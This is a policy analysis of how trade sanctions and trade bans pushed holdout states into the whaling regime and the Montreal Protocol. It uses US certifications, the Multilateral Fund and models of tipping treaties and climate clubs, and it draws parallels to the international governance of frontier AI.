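Japan took 5,519 whales under its objection before it gave up commercial whaling in 1987. It then turned to research permits. According to Sumi (1989), in *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States*, it first planned to take 825 minke and 50 sperm whales a year, but reduced this to 300 minke whales after the Commission asked it to hold off. The research institute sold the meat. Sumi, a Japanese professor of international law, argues that this was not commercial whaling because the proceeds paid for further research, but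 critics thought the research was a pretext. By Statista's count, Japan killed 17,637 whales under such permits between 1987 and 2019.

In 2014, in a case that Australia brought, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme did not qualify as scientific research. Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic the following season, but a year later it returned with a new programme and caught 335. The ruling bound Japan but covered only the earlier programme, so Japan could still use the exemption for scientific whaling.

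Japan left the Commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling openly, and its catch fell. It took 640 whales in 2018, including 334 in the Antarctic season that began that year, and 270 in 2022. Only members can issue research permits under the convention, so by leaving, Japan gave up its legal cover for hunting in the Antarctic. The Fisheries Agency of Japan says the country now hunts only in its own waters and calculates its catch limits by a method that the Commission adopted. The agency reported that Japan took 25 sei, 175 Bryde's and 30 fin whales in 2024, as well as some minke whales. By number of whales killed, Japan did more harm as a member with an exemption than it has as a non-party.

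### Non-members and their customers

In the 1970s some countries avoided the quotas by never joining the convention. In August 1979 Congress listed Chile, China, North Korea, Peru, Portugal, Spain and Taiwan as places outside the convention that still hunted whales commercially, and the list remains in the U.S. Code. Their hunting was leakage, because the quotas made whale products scarcer in member countries and gave outsiders a better market for theirs.

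The Commission couldn't bind non-members, but in resolutions of the late 1970s it called on its members to stop importing whale products from them and to stop supplying them with whaling ships and equipment. Japan, the largest market for whale meat, was a member, so a boycott that all members observed would have hurt them.

The boycott did not work as intended. Congress found "strong evidence" in 1979 that members were still importing from non-members, sometimes in growing amounts. The resolutions were only recommendations, and the Commission could not punish a member that ignored them. The importing countries would have borne the cost of the boycott, while everyone would have shared the benefit of more whales in the sea.

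### The Pelly and Packwood–Magnuson Amendments

The means of punishment came from American domestic law. Congress passed the Pelly Amendment in 1971, mainly with Atlantic salmon in mind, and a House committee widened it to cover other marine life. The Packwood–Magnuson Amendment followed in 1979 and was aimed squarely at whaling. Between them they work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Commerce determines that a country's nationals are hunting in a way that diminishes the effectiveness of the Commission's conservation programme.
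2. The Secretary certifies this to the president.
3. Under the Pelly Amendment, the president may then ban imports of fish products from that country, for as long as he thinks appropriate and as far as international trade rules permit. In 1992 Congress extended this power to other products.
4. Within 60 days the president must tell Congress what he has done. If he has imposed no ban, or only a partial one, he must explain why.
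5. Under the Packwood–Magnuson Amendment, certification automatically costs the country at least half of the fish that it may catch within 200 miles of the American coast.

The United States can certify a country that has broken no international rule. An objection under Article V released a government from the Commission's limit but didn't protect it from certification, and neither did staying out of the Commission.

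The president can choose whether to impose the import ban, but the loss of fishing rights follows automatically from certification. Hawes (1994), in *Norwegian Whaling and the Pelly Amendment*, considers the loss of fishing rights the milder penalty but calls it highly effective. Both can be true because a government has more reason to fear a modest penalty that is certain than a severe one that presidents keep declining to impose.

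That certainty depended on whether the Secretary had to certify. In 1984 Japan agreed with the United States to end commercial whaling by 1988, and in return the Secretary would not certify it in the meantime. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the Secretary had to certify any country that exceeded the Commission's limits. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. As Environmental Law Reporter's *Japan Whaling Ass'n v. American Cetacean Soc'y* (1986) summarises the ruling, neither amendment required the Secretary to certify Japan. This let officials offer to withhold the penalty in exchange for a promise to stop whaling.

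### What happened to the countries that Washington threatened

The first certification, of Japan and the Soviet Union in 1974, ended without a penalty. President Ford told Congress in January 1975 that both countries had since voted for the next season's quotas, and that an import ban would be expensive for Americans. Japan had sold $235 million worth of fish products to the United States in 1973, about 11% of American supplies. The Environmental Law Reporter complained that Ford's refusal to impose a ban, in what it considered a textbook case, made later threats unconvincing.

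The next threats were more successful. In 1978 the Secretary certified Chile, Peru and South Korea, which were whaling as non-members. All three agreed to join the Commission, and President Carter imposed no ban. The United States also threatened Japan's access to American fishing grounds, which was worth far more to Japan than whaling. Japan made its promise in 1984 and later withdrew its objection. The Secretary certified the Soviet Union in 1985, and it lost half its fishing allocation. Its commercial whaling ended two years later. Norway, certified in 1986, announced it would stop commercial whaling after the 1987 season.

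After that, the threats largely stopped working. In 1988 the Secretary certified Japan over its research whaling, and President Reagan applied the fishing penalty but declined to ban imports. By then the United States was reserving the fish in its waters for American boats, and Japan's allocation was already zero, so Japan lost nothing from the penalty. Japan had given up commercial whaling partly to keep fishing rights that it then lost, so it had little reason to make further concessions.

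When Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, the Secretary certified it again. Hawes quotes Norway's foreign minister, who had already told parliament that the government was "not prepared to give way to campaigns and sanctions". President Clinton had officials draw up a list of possible sanctions but imposed none, and by 1998 Norway's catch had risen from 157 whales a year to 625.

The United States also targeted Canada, which had left the Commission in 1982, stating that it no longer had any direct interest in whaling. In 1996 the Canadian government allowed Inuit hunters to kill two endangered bowhead whales, one of them from a population that might have numbered only 450, according to NOAA (1996), the American oceans agency. The Secretary certified Canada that December. Clinton decided against an import ban and took only minor measures, such as refusing to consider exceptions for Canadian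 seal products. Canada did not rejoin the Commission.

The United States certified Iceland in 2011 and again in 2014, with little visible effect. After the first certification, President Obama ordered only diplomatic measures. The second concerned Iceland's exports of whale meat, which the U.S. government said undermined the treaty on trade in endangered species. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Interior Certifies that Iceland's Commercial Whaling Undermines International Wildlife Conservation Treaty* notes that Iceland exported more than 1.6 million kilograms of fin whale products to Japan between 2008 and 2012. Obama again chose diplomacy over trade measures. Iceland killed 137 fin whales that summer and 155 the next.

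The United States never banned imports over whaling. Clinton used the Pelly Amendment to ban some imports from Taiwan in 1994, but that dispute was over tiger and rhinoceros parts. The United States did withdraw fishing rights over whaling, which reduced the amount of fish the Soviet Union could catch in 1985 but had no effect on Japan's catch in 1988. Some accounts of these laws say that the United States never imposed trade sanctions over whaling, which is correct only if sanctions exclude the loss of fishing rights.

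Counting sanctions is a poor way to judge whether the threat of them worked, because governments that gave way before certification don't appear in the list of cases. In 1981 the acting head of NOAA told a Senate committee that when his agency warned countries of an imminent sanction, "we find they change their behavior". He had an interest in saying so, since his agency prepared the certifications, but the concessions from 1978 to 1986 support his claim.

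Sumi raises a different objection, that such threats were legally doubtful and the moratorium was irrational. It protected the plentiful minke whale, while indigenous hunters in Alaska could still take the endangered bowhead. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Alaskan hunt was small and for subsistence. But the exception was awkward for the United States as the enforcing country, and it helped Japanese officials portray its pressure as a matter of taste.

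### Why whaling declined

Whaling declined in stages, for different reasons in each. Whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year in the early 1960s, roughly ten times as many as in 1986. Hakai Magazine places the peak about 20 years before the moratorium. Most of the decline came before the moratorium, probably because of depletion. Fleets hunted one large species after another until too few were left to be worth pursuing. An observer from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization told the Commission that by 1982 the minke was the only baleen whale (the group that filters food from the water) that still supported a significant industry.

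The much faster drop from 6,361 whales in 1986 to 288 in 1991 came about because governments decided to stop whaling. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union did so within a few years of an American threat, though the evidence that the threat mattered is weaker for the Soviet Union, which stopped at a time of wider economic and political change. Neither depletion nor falling demand explains the drop. Most of the whales killed in 1986 were minkes, and the fisheries scientist J. A. Gulland put the Antarctic minke population at half a million or more. Norway's catch fell from 373 in 1987 to 29 in 1988 and was back above 600 ten years later, and demand is unlikely to have fallen and recovered that quickly.

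Demand has mattered more since then. As early as 1971, the US Secretary of the Interior said that every whale product had a synthetic substitute, which left meat as the main use. The Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigns against whaling, describes a Norwegian market saturated by low demand. The unused quota is better evidence, since whalers who leave three quarters of it uncaught are evidently not limited by it. In Iceland, the only company that hunts fin whales stopped for two years after the 2011 earthquake in Japan damaged its market there. The American certification also came in 2011, so it could be mistaken for the cause.

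The effect of changed attitudes is harder to separate from the other causes, because attitudes worked partly through those causes. A UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium in 1972, and over the following decade enough countries without whaling fleets joined the Commission to provide the three-fourths majority. Public feeling also explains why Congress passed the two amendments. But disapproval alone did not stop Norway from resuming commercial whaling in 1993, or Japan in 2019. It may have more effect now, since Iceland is planning a ban although no sanction is pending. At the Commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that opened a path back to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Grenada, which was not a co-sponsor, withdrew the resolution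 on the last day.

### A large market against smaller producers

The Commission's own rules did little to move the holdouts. Much of the pressure that did move them came from the United States, which was unusually well placed to apply it. It had banned whaling by its own nationals in 1971, so it had no industry to protect. It controlled rich fishing grounds that other countries' fleets depended on, and American fishermen welcomed the fish that foreigners lost. Its economy was also far larger than that of any country it threatened, so Chile, Peru and Norway could do little to retaliate.

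The United States carried out only the threats that would do little harm to its own economy. A ban on Japanese fish would have raised prices in American shops, and no president was willing to impose one to protect whales. Barring a holdout's goods is more likely to change its policy when the country imposing the ban can do without them, as the United States could with whale meat but not with fish.

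In frontier AI, the United States is now the producer state, and the governments that want a regime would have to threaten a country with a larger market than any of theirs. Most of them also rely on American models and chips. If they shut those products out, their own companies and ministries would lose tools they use every day, whereas the United States gave up nothing it wanted when it cut the Soviet fleet's fishing allocation.

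## The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-parties

Under the whaling treaty, pressure on holdouts came mostly from American law. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, itself bans trade in those chemicals with non-parties. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, but the parties used several other inducements alongside the ban. Supporters of trade bans in other fields still cite the protocol as proof that a ban can bring in holdouts.

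The most important of the chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. By the 1980s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronic circuits. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs last long enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone and so lets in more ultraviolet radiation. A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

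The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978 and later pushed for international controls. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, named the European Community, which then had twelve members, as the main opponent. Japan and the Soviet Union also opposed controls. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that the United States wanted a 95% cut by the end of the century, but the negotiators settled on a 50% cut. The first version of the treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Within five years the parties agreed that developed countries would stop making and using nearly all of them by the end of 1995.

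Parties to this treaty have much less room to opt out than whaling states do. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allows no reservations. A two-thirds majority can bring forward the deadlines for a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the new dates bind every party, including those that voted against the change. A party may withdraw after four years, on one year's notice, but the ban on trade with non-parties then applies to it.

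### What Article 4 forbids

Article 4's first provision barred parties from importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties, starting on 1 January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. A factory in a country that stayed outside the treaty therefore lost its customers in every country that had joined.

The rule on exports was weaker at first. The 1987 wording, in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*, barred only developing-country parties from exporting the chemicals to non-parties, and only from 1993. Developed countries instead faced a change in how their consumption was calculated. The treaty limits each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tons, imported none and exported 40, including ten to non-parties, would have had a consumption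 of 60 tons under the old rule and 70 under the new one. This gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join. In 1990 the parties agreed that all of them would stop exporting to non-parties, also from 1993.

Article 4 also covers products that contain the chemicals. In 1991 the parties adopted a list of six product categories, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of the listed products from non-parties. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated Article 4 for the United States, explained the commercial reason for the ban in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. He said the early substitutes cost more and worked slightly less well, so a refrigerator made with CFCs would have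 been cheaper. Without the ban, manufacturers in non-parties could have taken over the American market.

The most far-reaching clause concerned products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as computer chips washed in a CFC solvent or food flash-frozen with CFCs. The negotiators could not agree to ban such products in 1987, so they promised a study of whether a ban was feasible. The treaty's technical panel reported in 1993 that laboratories could find traces of the chemicals in some products, but only at great expense, and could find nothing in others, including electronics cleaned with CFCs. The panel concluded that testing would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer was worth. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the parties accepted that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to keep the question under review.

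Customs officers struggled to stop illegal trade even in the chemicals themselves. By 1997 smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year, according to the OECD. Trade in recycled CFCs was still legal, so a smuggler could label new CFCs as recycled. Much of the smuggling took place between parties to the treaty, because developing countries could go on making CFCs that developed countries had given up.

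Article 4 also requires parties to discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and forbids subsidies for exports of equipment that would help a non-party produce them. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives is exempt.

The treaty also exempts a non-party from the trade bans if a meeting of the parties finds, from data the country has submitted, that it fully complies with the treaty's limits. Reinstein said the negotiators added this exemption because world trade rules forbid discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes how a committee of ten parties checked the data. Reinstein remembered Colombia as the only country that used the exemption. A government that doesn't want to join the treaty can therefore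 keep its trade by showing that it has made the same cuts.

UNEP's *Article 4*, the amended text, also treats a party as a non-party for any newly added chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A country that joined in 1989 but did not accept the later amendments could therefore still face the ban on trade in the chemicals they added.

### Whether the treaty could have started without the United States

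To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 of the chemicals it controlled. The consumption requirement prevented the treaty from binding only small consumers while the large ones stayed out.

The negotiators argued over this threshold until the last days. The draft let countries with a combined 40% of world production block the treaty, so it could take effect once the United States and one other large producer ratified. Shortly before the signing, the American delegation proposed that any country with at least 10% be able to block it alone, which would have given Japan and the Soviet Union a veto. Officials said they wanted to protect American industry from competitors in countries that ignored the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*.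 The head of New Zealand's delegation compared the idea to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch". The final rule lay between the two proposals.

The OECD study gives 1986 consumption for the European Community and 19 countries, in tons weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. These figures add up to about 1.15 million tons.

| Consumer | 1986 consumption (weighted tons) | Share of the listed total |
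|---|---|---|
| United States | 364,000 | 31.7% |
| European Community | 343,000 | 29.9% |
| Japan | 135,000 | 11.8% |
| Russia and Ukraine | 130,850 | 11.4% |
| China | 46,600 | 4.1% |
| Fourteen other countries | 127,440 | 11.1% |

The countries on the list other than the United States had 68.3%, just above the required two-thirds, so the treaty could formally have taken effect without American ratification. But the margin was only about 18,300 tons, so the threshold would not have been met if Australia, which used 18,600 tons, had also stayed out.

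In practice there was no such margin, because very few developing countries except Mexico joined before the middle of 1990. Mexico and the industrialised countries on the list other than the United States accounted for 60%. The list leaves out many smaller consumers, such as Sweden and Switzerland, but to make up the difference they would all have had to ratify, and together they would have had to use around 227,000 tons, well over one and a half times as much as Japan. The treaty could not realistically have taken effect on 1 January 1989 without the United States.

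The same was true of the European Community, since the other industrialised countries and Mexico would have reached only about 62% without it. But the United States, the Community and Japan together had 73%, so they could start the treaty over everyone else's objections. Any ban on trade with outsiders would then cover most of the world market.

### How membership grew

Twenty-three states and the European Community signed the treaty in September 1987. By June 1991, 71 states and the Community had ratified it (Gallagher, 1991). The OECD counted 163 parties in September 1997. Membership became universal in September 2009, when East Timor joined and brought the total to 196 (de Anzizu, *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, 2023).

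The trade bans and the other inducements were introduced at almost the same time, as the table shows. The Multilateral Fund, in the last column, pays developing countries the extra cost of giving up the chemicals.

| Date | Parties | Trade bans in force | Other inducements |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1989 | at least 11 | none | ten extra years for developing countries |
| June 1991 | 72 | imports of the main CFCs and halons | Multilateral Fund, agreed in June 1990 |
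| September 1997 | 163 | also exports, imports of listed products, and trade in the chemicals added in 1990 | about $1.3 billion agreed for the Fund, 1991–1999 |
| September 2009 | 196 | also trade in further chemicals, such as the pesticide methyl bromide | Fund still operating |

Judging by the dates alone, either the trade ban or the Fund could explain why developing countries joined. Membership grew rapidly only after the parties agreed to create the Fund. If the threat of a trade ban had been enough, more developing countries should have joined in the first two and a half years, since they had known about the import ban since 1987 and it came into force in January 1990. But a country that bought its CFCs abroad had little to fear until 1993, when parties were due to stop selling to non-parties, so it could sensibly wait until 1991 or 1992 and then join because of the trade ban.

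The last twelve years of growth in membership is weak evidence about either. The 24 countries still outside in 1997 together had about 120 million people, and they neither produced nor consumed significant amounts of the chemicals. Most were newly formed or at war.

### South Korea, China and India

South Korea is the best example of a country that joined because of trade. The Americans had tried to bring South Korea into the negotiations because its industry was growing fast, but it didn't come. Reinstein said that "the whole point" of Article 4 was to tell countries like Korea that they would not gain commercially by staying out.

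Korea would probably have become self-sufficient in CFCs, since its factories made 36% of what the country used in 1989 and 52% a year later. Switching to substitutes was expected to cost much more than Korea could hope to get from the Fund. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and its main markets were the United States and Europe. It joined the treaty in 1992.

The OECD study also notes that Korea had other reasons for joining, such as public concern about ozone, help with new technology and the extra time for developing countries. Money was probably not the decisive reason. The treaty gives special treatment only to developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. Korea went over that limit after joining and lost its status as a developing country. When it regained the status in 1994, it agreed not to draw on the Fund.

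The timing of Korea's decision shows how much the threat depended on uncertainty. Some Korean exports, such as refrigerators, were on the list of products containing CFCs. But much of the electronics industry used the chemicals only as solvents, so the threat to its exports came from the possible ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them. The parties abandoned that ban in 1993, the year after Korea joined. Had Korean officials known the study's outcome in advance, they might have advised the government to wait.

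China and India were in a stronger position. They had almost 40% of the world's population, and their CFC use was low but likely to grow as more people could afford refrigerators. Both had home markets large enough to support an industry that sold nothing to the parties. They said openly that they would join only if they received enough financial help, and at a meeting in London in 1990 the developed countries agreed to pay.

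The Fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and the parties set aside another $80 million for the accession of China and India. Seven developed and seven developing countries run it, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group if they can't reach consensus. A country that didn't report its use of the chemicals could lose its payments. Victor found that this threat was made only once, against Mauritania, and that it worked almost immediately. The money also led some countries to quickly build new capacity to make the chemicals so that they could claim more compensation for closing it.

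China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, although Chinese companies that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more than before. The treaty's ban on imported refrigerators did not begin until 1993, so it can't have caused the fall directly. Foreign buyers may have expected the ban, or they may have stopped wanting refrigerators with CFCs in them. Either way, exporters had a reason to give up CFCs before the ban began.

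### DuPont and the substitutes

American producers sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year in the late 1980s, and $128 billion worth of equipment in the United States depended on them. The industry at first campaigned against hasty regulation and insisted that no acceptable alternatives existed. In October 1986, DuPont, the largest American producer, announced that substitutes for the main CFCs could be on sale in large quantities within five years with the right incentives.

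Substitutes for CFCs were more expensive, so few customers would buy them unless CFCs were limited. But a limit that applied only in the United States would have hurt DuPont, because foreign companies could have kept selling the cheaper product. Gallagher writes that the United States was particularly worried about this, since its industries stood to lose most from further rules at home without matching rules abroad. Once further domestic rules looked likely, DuPont had good reason to want its foreign competitors bound by the same limits.

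The main British producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), had no substitutes ready. Reinstein described the talks as partly a contest between companies that could move into the new market and companies that were behind. The dispute over what to limit was also partly commercial. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40% of what they made, so they could have met the limit by cutting exports, which would have kept their own customers supplied but left countries that depended on those exports short. The two sides agreed to limit both production and consumption.

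This commercial interest helps explain why the American government could press for a strict treaty without fighting its own industry. It is weaker evidence about DuPont's motives, because the Antarctic ozone hole had become public the year before the announcement and might also have changed the company's mind. It also doesn't explain why Korea or India joined, since neither had any obligation to help DuPont.

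The substitutes for CFCs also influenced every country's decision, since they were cheaper and arrived sooner than almost anyone had expected. In 1989 DuPont predicted that alternatives from outside its own family of chemicals, such as water-based cleaning, would replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and by 1993 it had raised that figure to 49%. Texas Instruments changed how it made circuit boards and saved over $300,000 a year in cleaning costs. As replacing CFCs became cheaper, governments needed less pressure or money to persuade them to join. Large multinational companies were also making clear that they would abandon CFCs, so a country that stayed out risked being left with obsolete factories.

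### How much credit the trade ban deserves

The negotiators later disagreed about the trade ban's main purpose. Some thought it was to get as many countries as possible to join, while others thought it was to stop companies from moving their factories to non-parties and that wider membership was a side effect. Duncan Brack, who wrote a book on the treaty's trade provisions, concludes that these provisions contributed significantly to attracting members and limiting ozone depletion.

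A ban meant to increase membership fails if a country refuses to join, but a ban meant to prevent leakage can still work, because a factory that moves to that country can't sell its products back to the parties. The exemption for non-parties that comply makes more sense if the aim was to limit the chemicals rather than to increase membership.

There are very few documented cases of factories moving to escape the treaty, which suggests that the trade ban deterred them. But companies may also have stayed because nearly every country soon joined, so they would have faced the same rules wherever they moved, although moving to a developing country might have delayed those rules by up to ten years.

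The claim about membership is harder to test. De Anzizu argues that a treaty on plastic pollution should ban trade with non-parties, and attributes the Montreal Protocol's universal membership to its trade provisions. That countries joined after the ban was adopted does not show that they joined because of it. All countries faced the same ban, so there is no comparison group that was offered only the Fund or faced only the ban. According to the OECD study, the factors cannot be separated. A quarter of a century later, Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo (2022), in *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers*, still found few rigorous statistical studies of the treaty's effects.

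Differences between countries provide some evidence. Korea depended on exports and joined with little or no money, while China and India depended much less on exports and held out until the money was offered. This is consistent with a trade ban working mainly on states that need the parties' markets, while states with large markets of their own want payment. However, three countries are a small sample, and researchers who already believe in trade bans are more likely to write about Korea than about a country that joined to get a training programme.

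The treaty's amendments provide another test of the trade ban, because a country that has already joined can still be a non-party for the newer chemicals. In 1990 the parties added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs, and a ban on trading these with countries that had not accepted the amendment followed in August 1993. By 1997, 47 of the 163 parties had still not ratified it. Abman and colleagues note that ratification did not become universal until 2012. Some of the slow countries may have used hardly any of the chemicals or had slow parliaments, but the ban did not put enough pressure on them to ratify within four years.

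The Fund and the trade ban most plausibly made each other more effective. The Fund brought in China and India, which the ban probably could not have done. Their accession removed the largest potential market outside the treaty, which made staying out a worse choice for everyone else. This was a tipping point, after which each new member made it harder for the rest to refuse. Without the ban, Korea could have kept using cheap solvents and sold its electronics to countries that had given those solvents up. Cheap substitutes might eventually have brought everyone in without either measure, but protection for the ozone layer would have come later.

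### The leading producer was already inside

For AI, the most important fact about the ozone treaty is that the largest producers bargained over its limits before joining. The United States was the largest consumer of the chemicals on the OECD's list. Together with the European Community, it made about three-quarters of the world's CFCs, according to Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air*. Both signed in September 1987, more than two years before the first trade ban began. The European governments had opposed strict controls, but they got a smaller cut than Washington wanted and a formula they could accept. The Soviet Union got permission to finish factories it was already building. The trade bans then mainly affected countries outside this group of producers.

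Those countries were small compared with the United States, which used 32 times as much of the chemicals as Korea in 1986 and was one of Korea's most important customers. A ban threatened Korea with large losses at little cost to the United States. If the United States had stayed out, its companies would have had the largest home market in the world, and the remaining countries would have had to shut out American goods while trying to get the treaty started.

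In frontier AI, the United States would be in Korea's position. The other states have only about 28% of the world's AI compute, so a treaty that applied the ozone threshold to compute instead of consumption could not take effect without American ratification. Its drafters could choose a lower threshold, but they would then be asking states with a minority of the compute to exclude the country that has most of it.

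American companies also have less reason to ask for such a treaty than DuPont had. DuPont expected limits at home and wanted its rivals to face them too. The US government now mostly relies on voluntary testing of AI models before release, so an American developer that supports international limits would be asking for restrictions it can otherwise avoid. If Congress passed strict rules for frontier AI, that developer would have a strong commercial reason to want them applied in China and Europe as well.

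## When exclusion from trade makes a holdout join

South Korea joined the ozone treaty when its electronics exports were at risk, but Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 despite the threat of American sanctions. Economists have tried to explain such differences mainly by studying environmental treaties, which suffer from free-riding because a state benefits from other states' restraint even if it shows none itself. Scott Barrett worked out how a ban on trade with non-parties can overcome free-riding, and William Nordhaus proposed a milder penalty for climate policy.

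### Ten states and a tipping point

An invented example shows how a trade ban works. Ten equal states make a harmful product. Each time one of them brings it under control, all ten gain 1 a year, including the state that acts, but control costs that state 4. A state therefore loses 3 by acting, whatever the others do. If all ten act, each gains 10 and pays 4, so each is 6 better off than if none had acted. But since each state does better by refusing, none acts and all miss out on the 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

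Now suppose that some of the states sign a treaty that requires control and bans trade with non-parties. Each party and each non-party that the ban cuts off from one another lose 0.6 apiece. A state is deciding whether to join when *k* of the other nine have already done so:

- If it joins, it gets (*k* + 1) − 4 − 0.6 × (9 − *k*), because it loses its trade with the states still outside.
- If it stays out, it gets *k* − 0.6*k*, because it benefits from the parties' controls for free but loses its trade with them.

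The difference is 1.2*k* − 8.4.

| Others already inside | Joining | Staying out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.4 | 0 | −8.4 |
| 3 | −3.6 | 1.2 | −4.8 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 2.0 | −2.4 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The tipping point is seven other members. A state does better outside the agreement with fewer than that and inside it with more. No participation and full participation are both stable, because no state wants to join first or to leave once every state has joined.

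Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the decision to join now resembles a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what most of the others do. Using a formal model, he found in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997) that a credible threat of trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum-participation clause, which delays its start until enough states have joined. No country then loses any trade, because none stays outside. A chapter of his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) covers such "tipping treaties".

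A successful threat therefore leaves little evidence. Barrett writes that countries never had to apply the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, but the ban on importing ozone-depleting chemicals took effect in 1990, while most developing countries were still outside the treaty. The claim holds for the proposed ban on goods made with those chemicals, which the parties dropped.

*How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz, 2024) gives two more examples. The main treaty on pollution from ships lets member countries keep substandard tankers out of their ports, and over 99% of oil shipped by sea now travels in tankers that meet its specifications. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the ozone treaty to a group of powerful greenhouse gases, with a trade measure that takes effect once enough countries have joined. It won strong bipartisan support in the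 US Senate. The United States can therefore join a treaty that includes a trade ban, although American makers of the replacement gases had also lobbied for this one.

### Why anyone would carry out the threat

A trade ban also hurts the states that impose it, so a holdout may doubt that they will go through with it. Harsher penalties put more pressure on the holdout but usually do more harm to the states imposing them, which makes the threat less believable. This is why Barrett thinks cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good. Large gains from cooperation usually come with a strong temptation to free-ride, which only a severe penalty can overcome.

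In his view, leakage made the ozone treaty's trade ban credible because it gave the parties a selfish reason to shut out goods from factories in non-parties. Leakage weakens a treaty without trade measures, but it makes a threat to use such measures more believable.

Barrett also argues that sanctions are morally acceptable against free-riders, but not against a country that has little interest in the treaty's aim and would be paying for other people's benefit. The ozone treaty dealt with this by compensating developing countries. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he adds that blunt trade restrictions in support of an unfair agreement might only start a trade war.

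### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes a penalty meant to benefit the countries imposing it. Members agree on a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, and each puts the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. When a large economy taxes imports lightly, foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling there, so they bear part of the tax. Up to a certain rate, the importing country gains overall. A complete ban lacks this advantage because a country earns nothing on goods it turns away.

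Taxing all imports also avoids having to work out how much carbon went into each product. A tariff based on carbon content would miss most of the harm anyway. American coal-fired power stations, for instance, are a major source of emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $25 a ton, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible benefit, but at $100 even high tariffs mostly failed. The cost of cutting emissions climbs steeply as the carbon price rises, while the cost of being shut out stays the same. A trade penalty strong enough to enforce a modest limit may therefore be far too weak to enforce a strict one.

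In one of his calculations, all the other rich countries have joined at $25 a ton and the United States is deciding whether to follow. It would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but gain $44.1 billion with a 4% tariff. Only $15.6 billion of that $52.3 billion difference is harm that the United States would suffer by staying outside. The other $36.7 billion is what it would gain as a member from the tariff on countries still outside, which would disappear once everyone had joined.

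These results depend on some generous assumptions. Governments in the model pursue only their country's economic welfare, though Nordhaus acknowledges that history is full of "wooden-headed actions" by states. A government that rejects international regulation on principle might stay out even at a loss. The model also leaves out harms with a catastrophic threshold, which Nordhaus says would raise different problems. Most importantly, it assumes that no country retaliates. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to forbid retaliation, but a country that expects to be a target has no reason to accept that amendment.

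### What retaliation changes

Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, assume that outsiders retaliate with the same tariff. They find that tariffs then help hold a coalition together only if it contains more than (*N* + 1)/2 of the *N* countries. In a smaller coalition, each member has more outsiders imposing tariffs on it than fellow members, so the tariffs give it a reason to leave.

The ten-state example follows the same rule because its ban hurts both sides equally. The ban adds 0.6*k* − 0.6 × (9 − *k*) to the value of joining, which is positive only if at least five others are inside, making a coalition of six, just above the threshold of 5.5. The tipping point is higher, at seven, because the ban must also offset the 3 that a state loses by controlling the product.

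Hagen and Schneider also ran a detailed model of world trade with a 2% tariff and climate damage of $25 a ton. If outsiders retaliated, starting a club alone would cost the United States roughly $10 billion and China roughly $30 billion. Leaving a club that everyone else had joined would still be costly for both. Retaliation therefore makes a club much harder to start than to maintain. In *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, a summary of a later version of the study, they write that sanctions can work only if both Europe and the United States are members.

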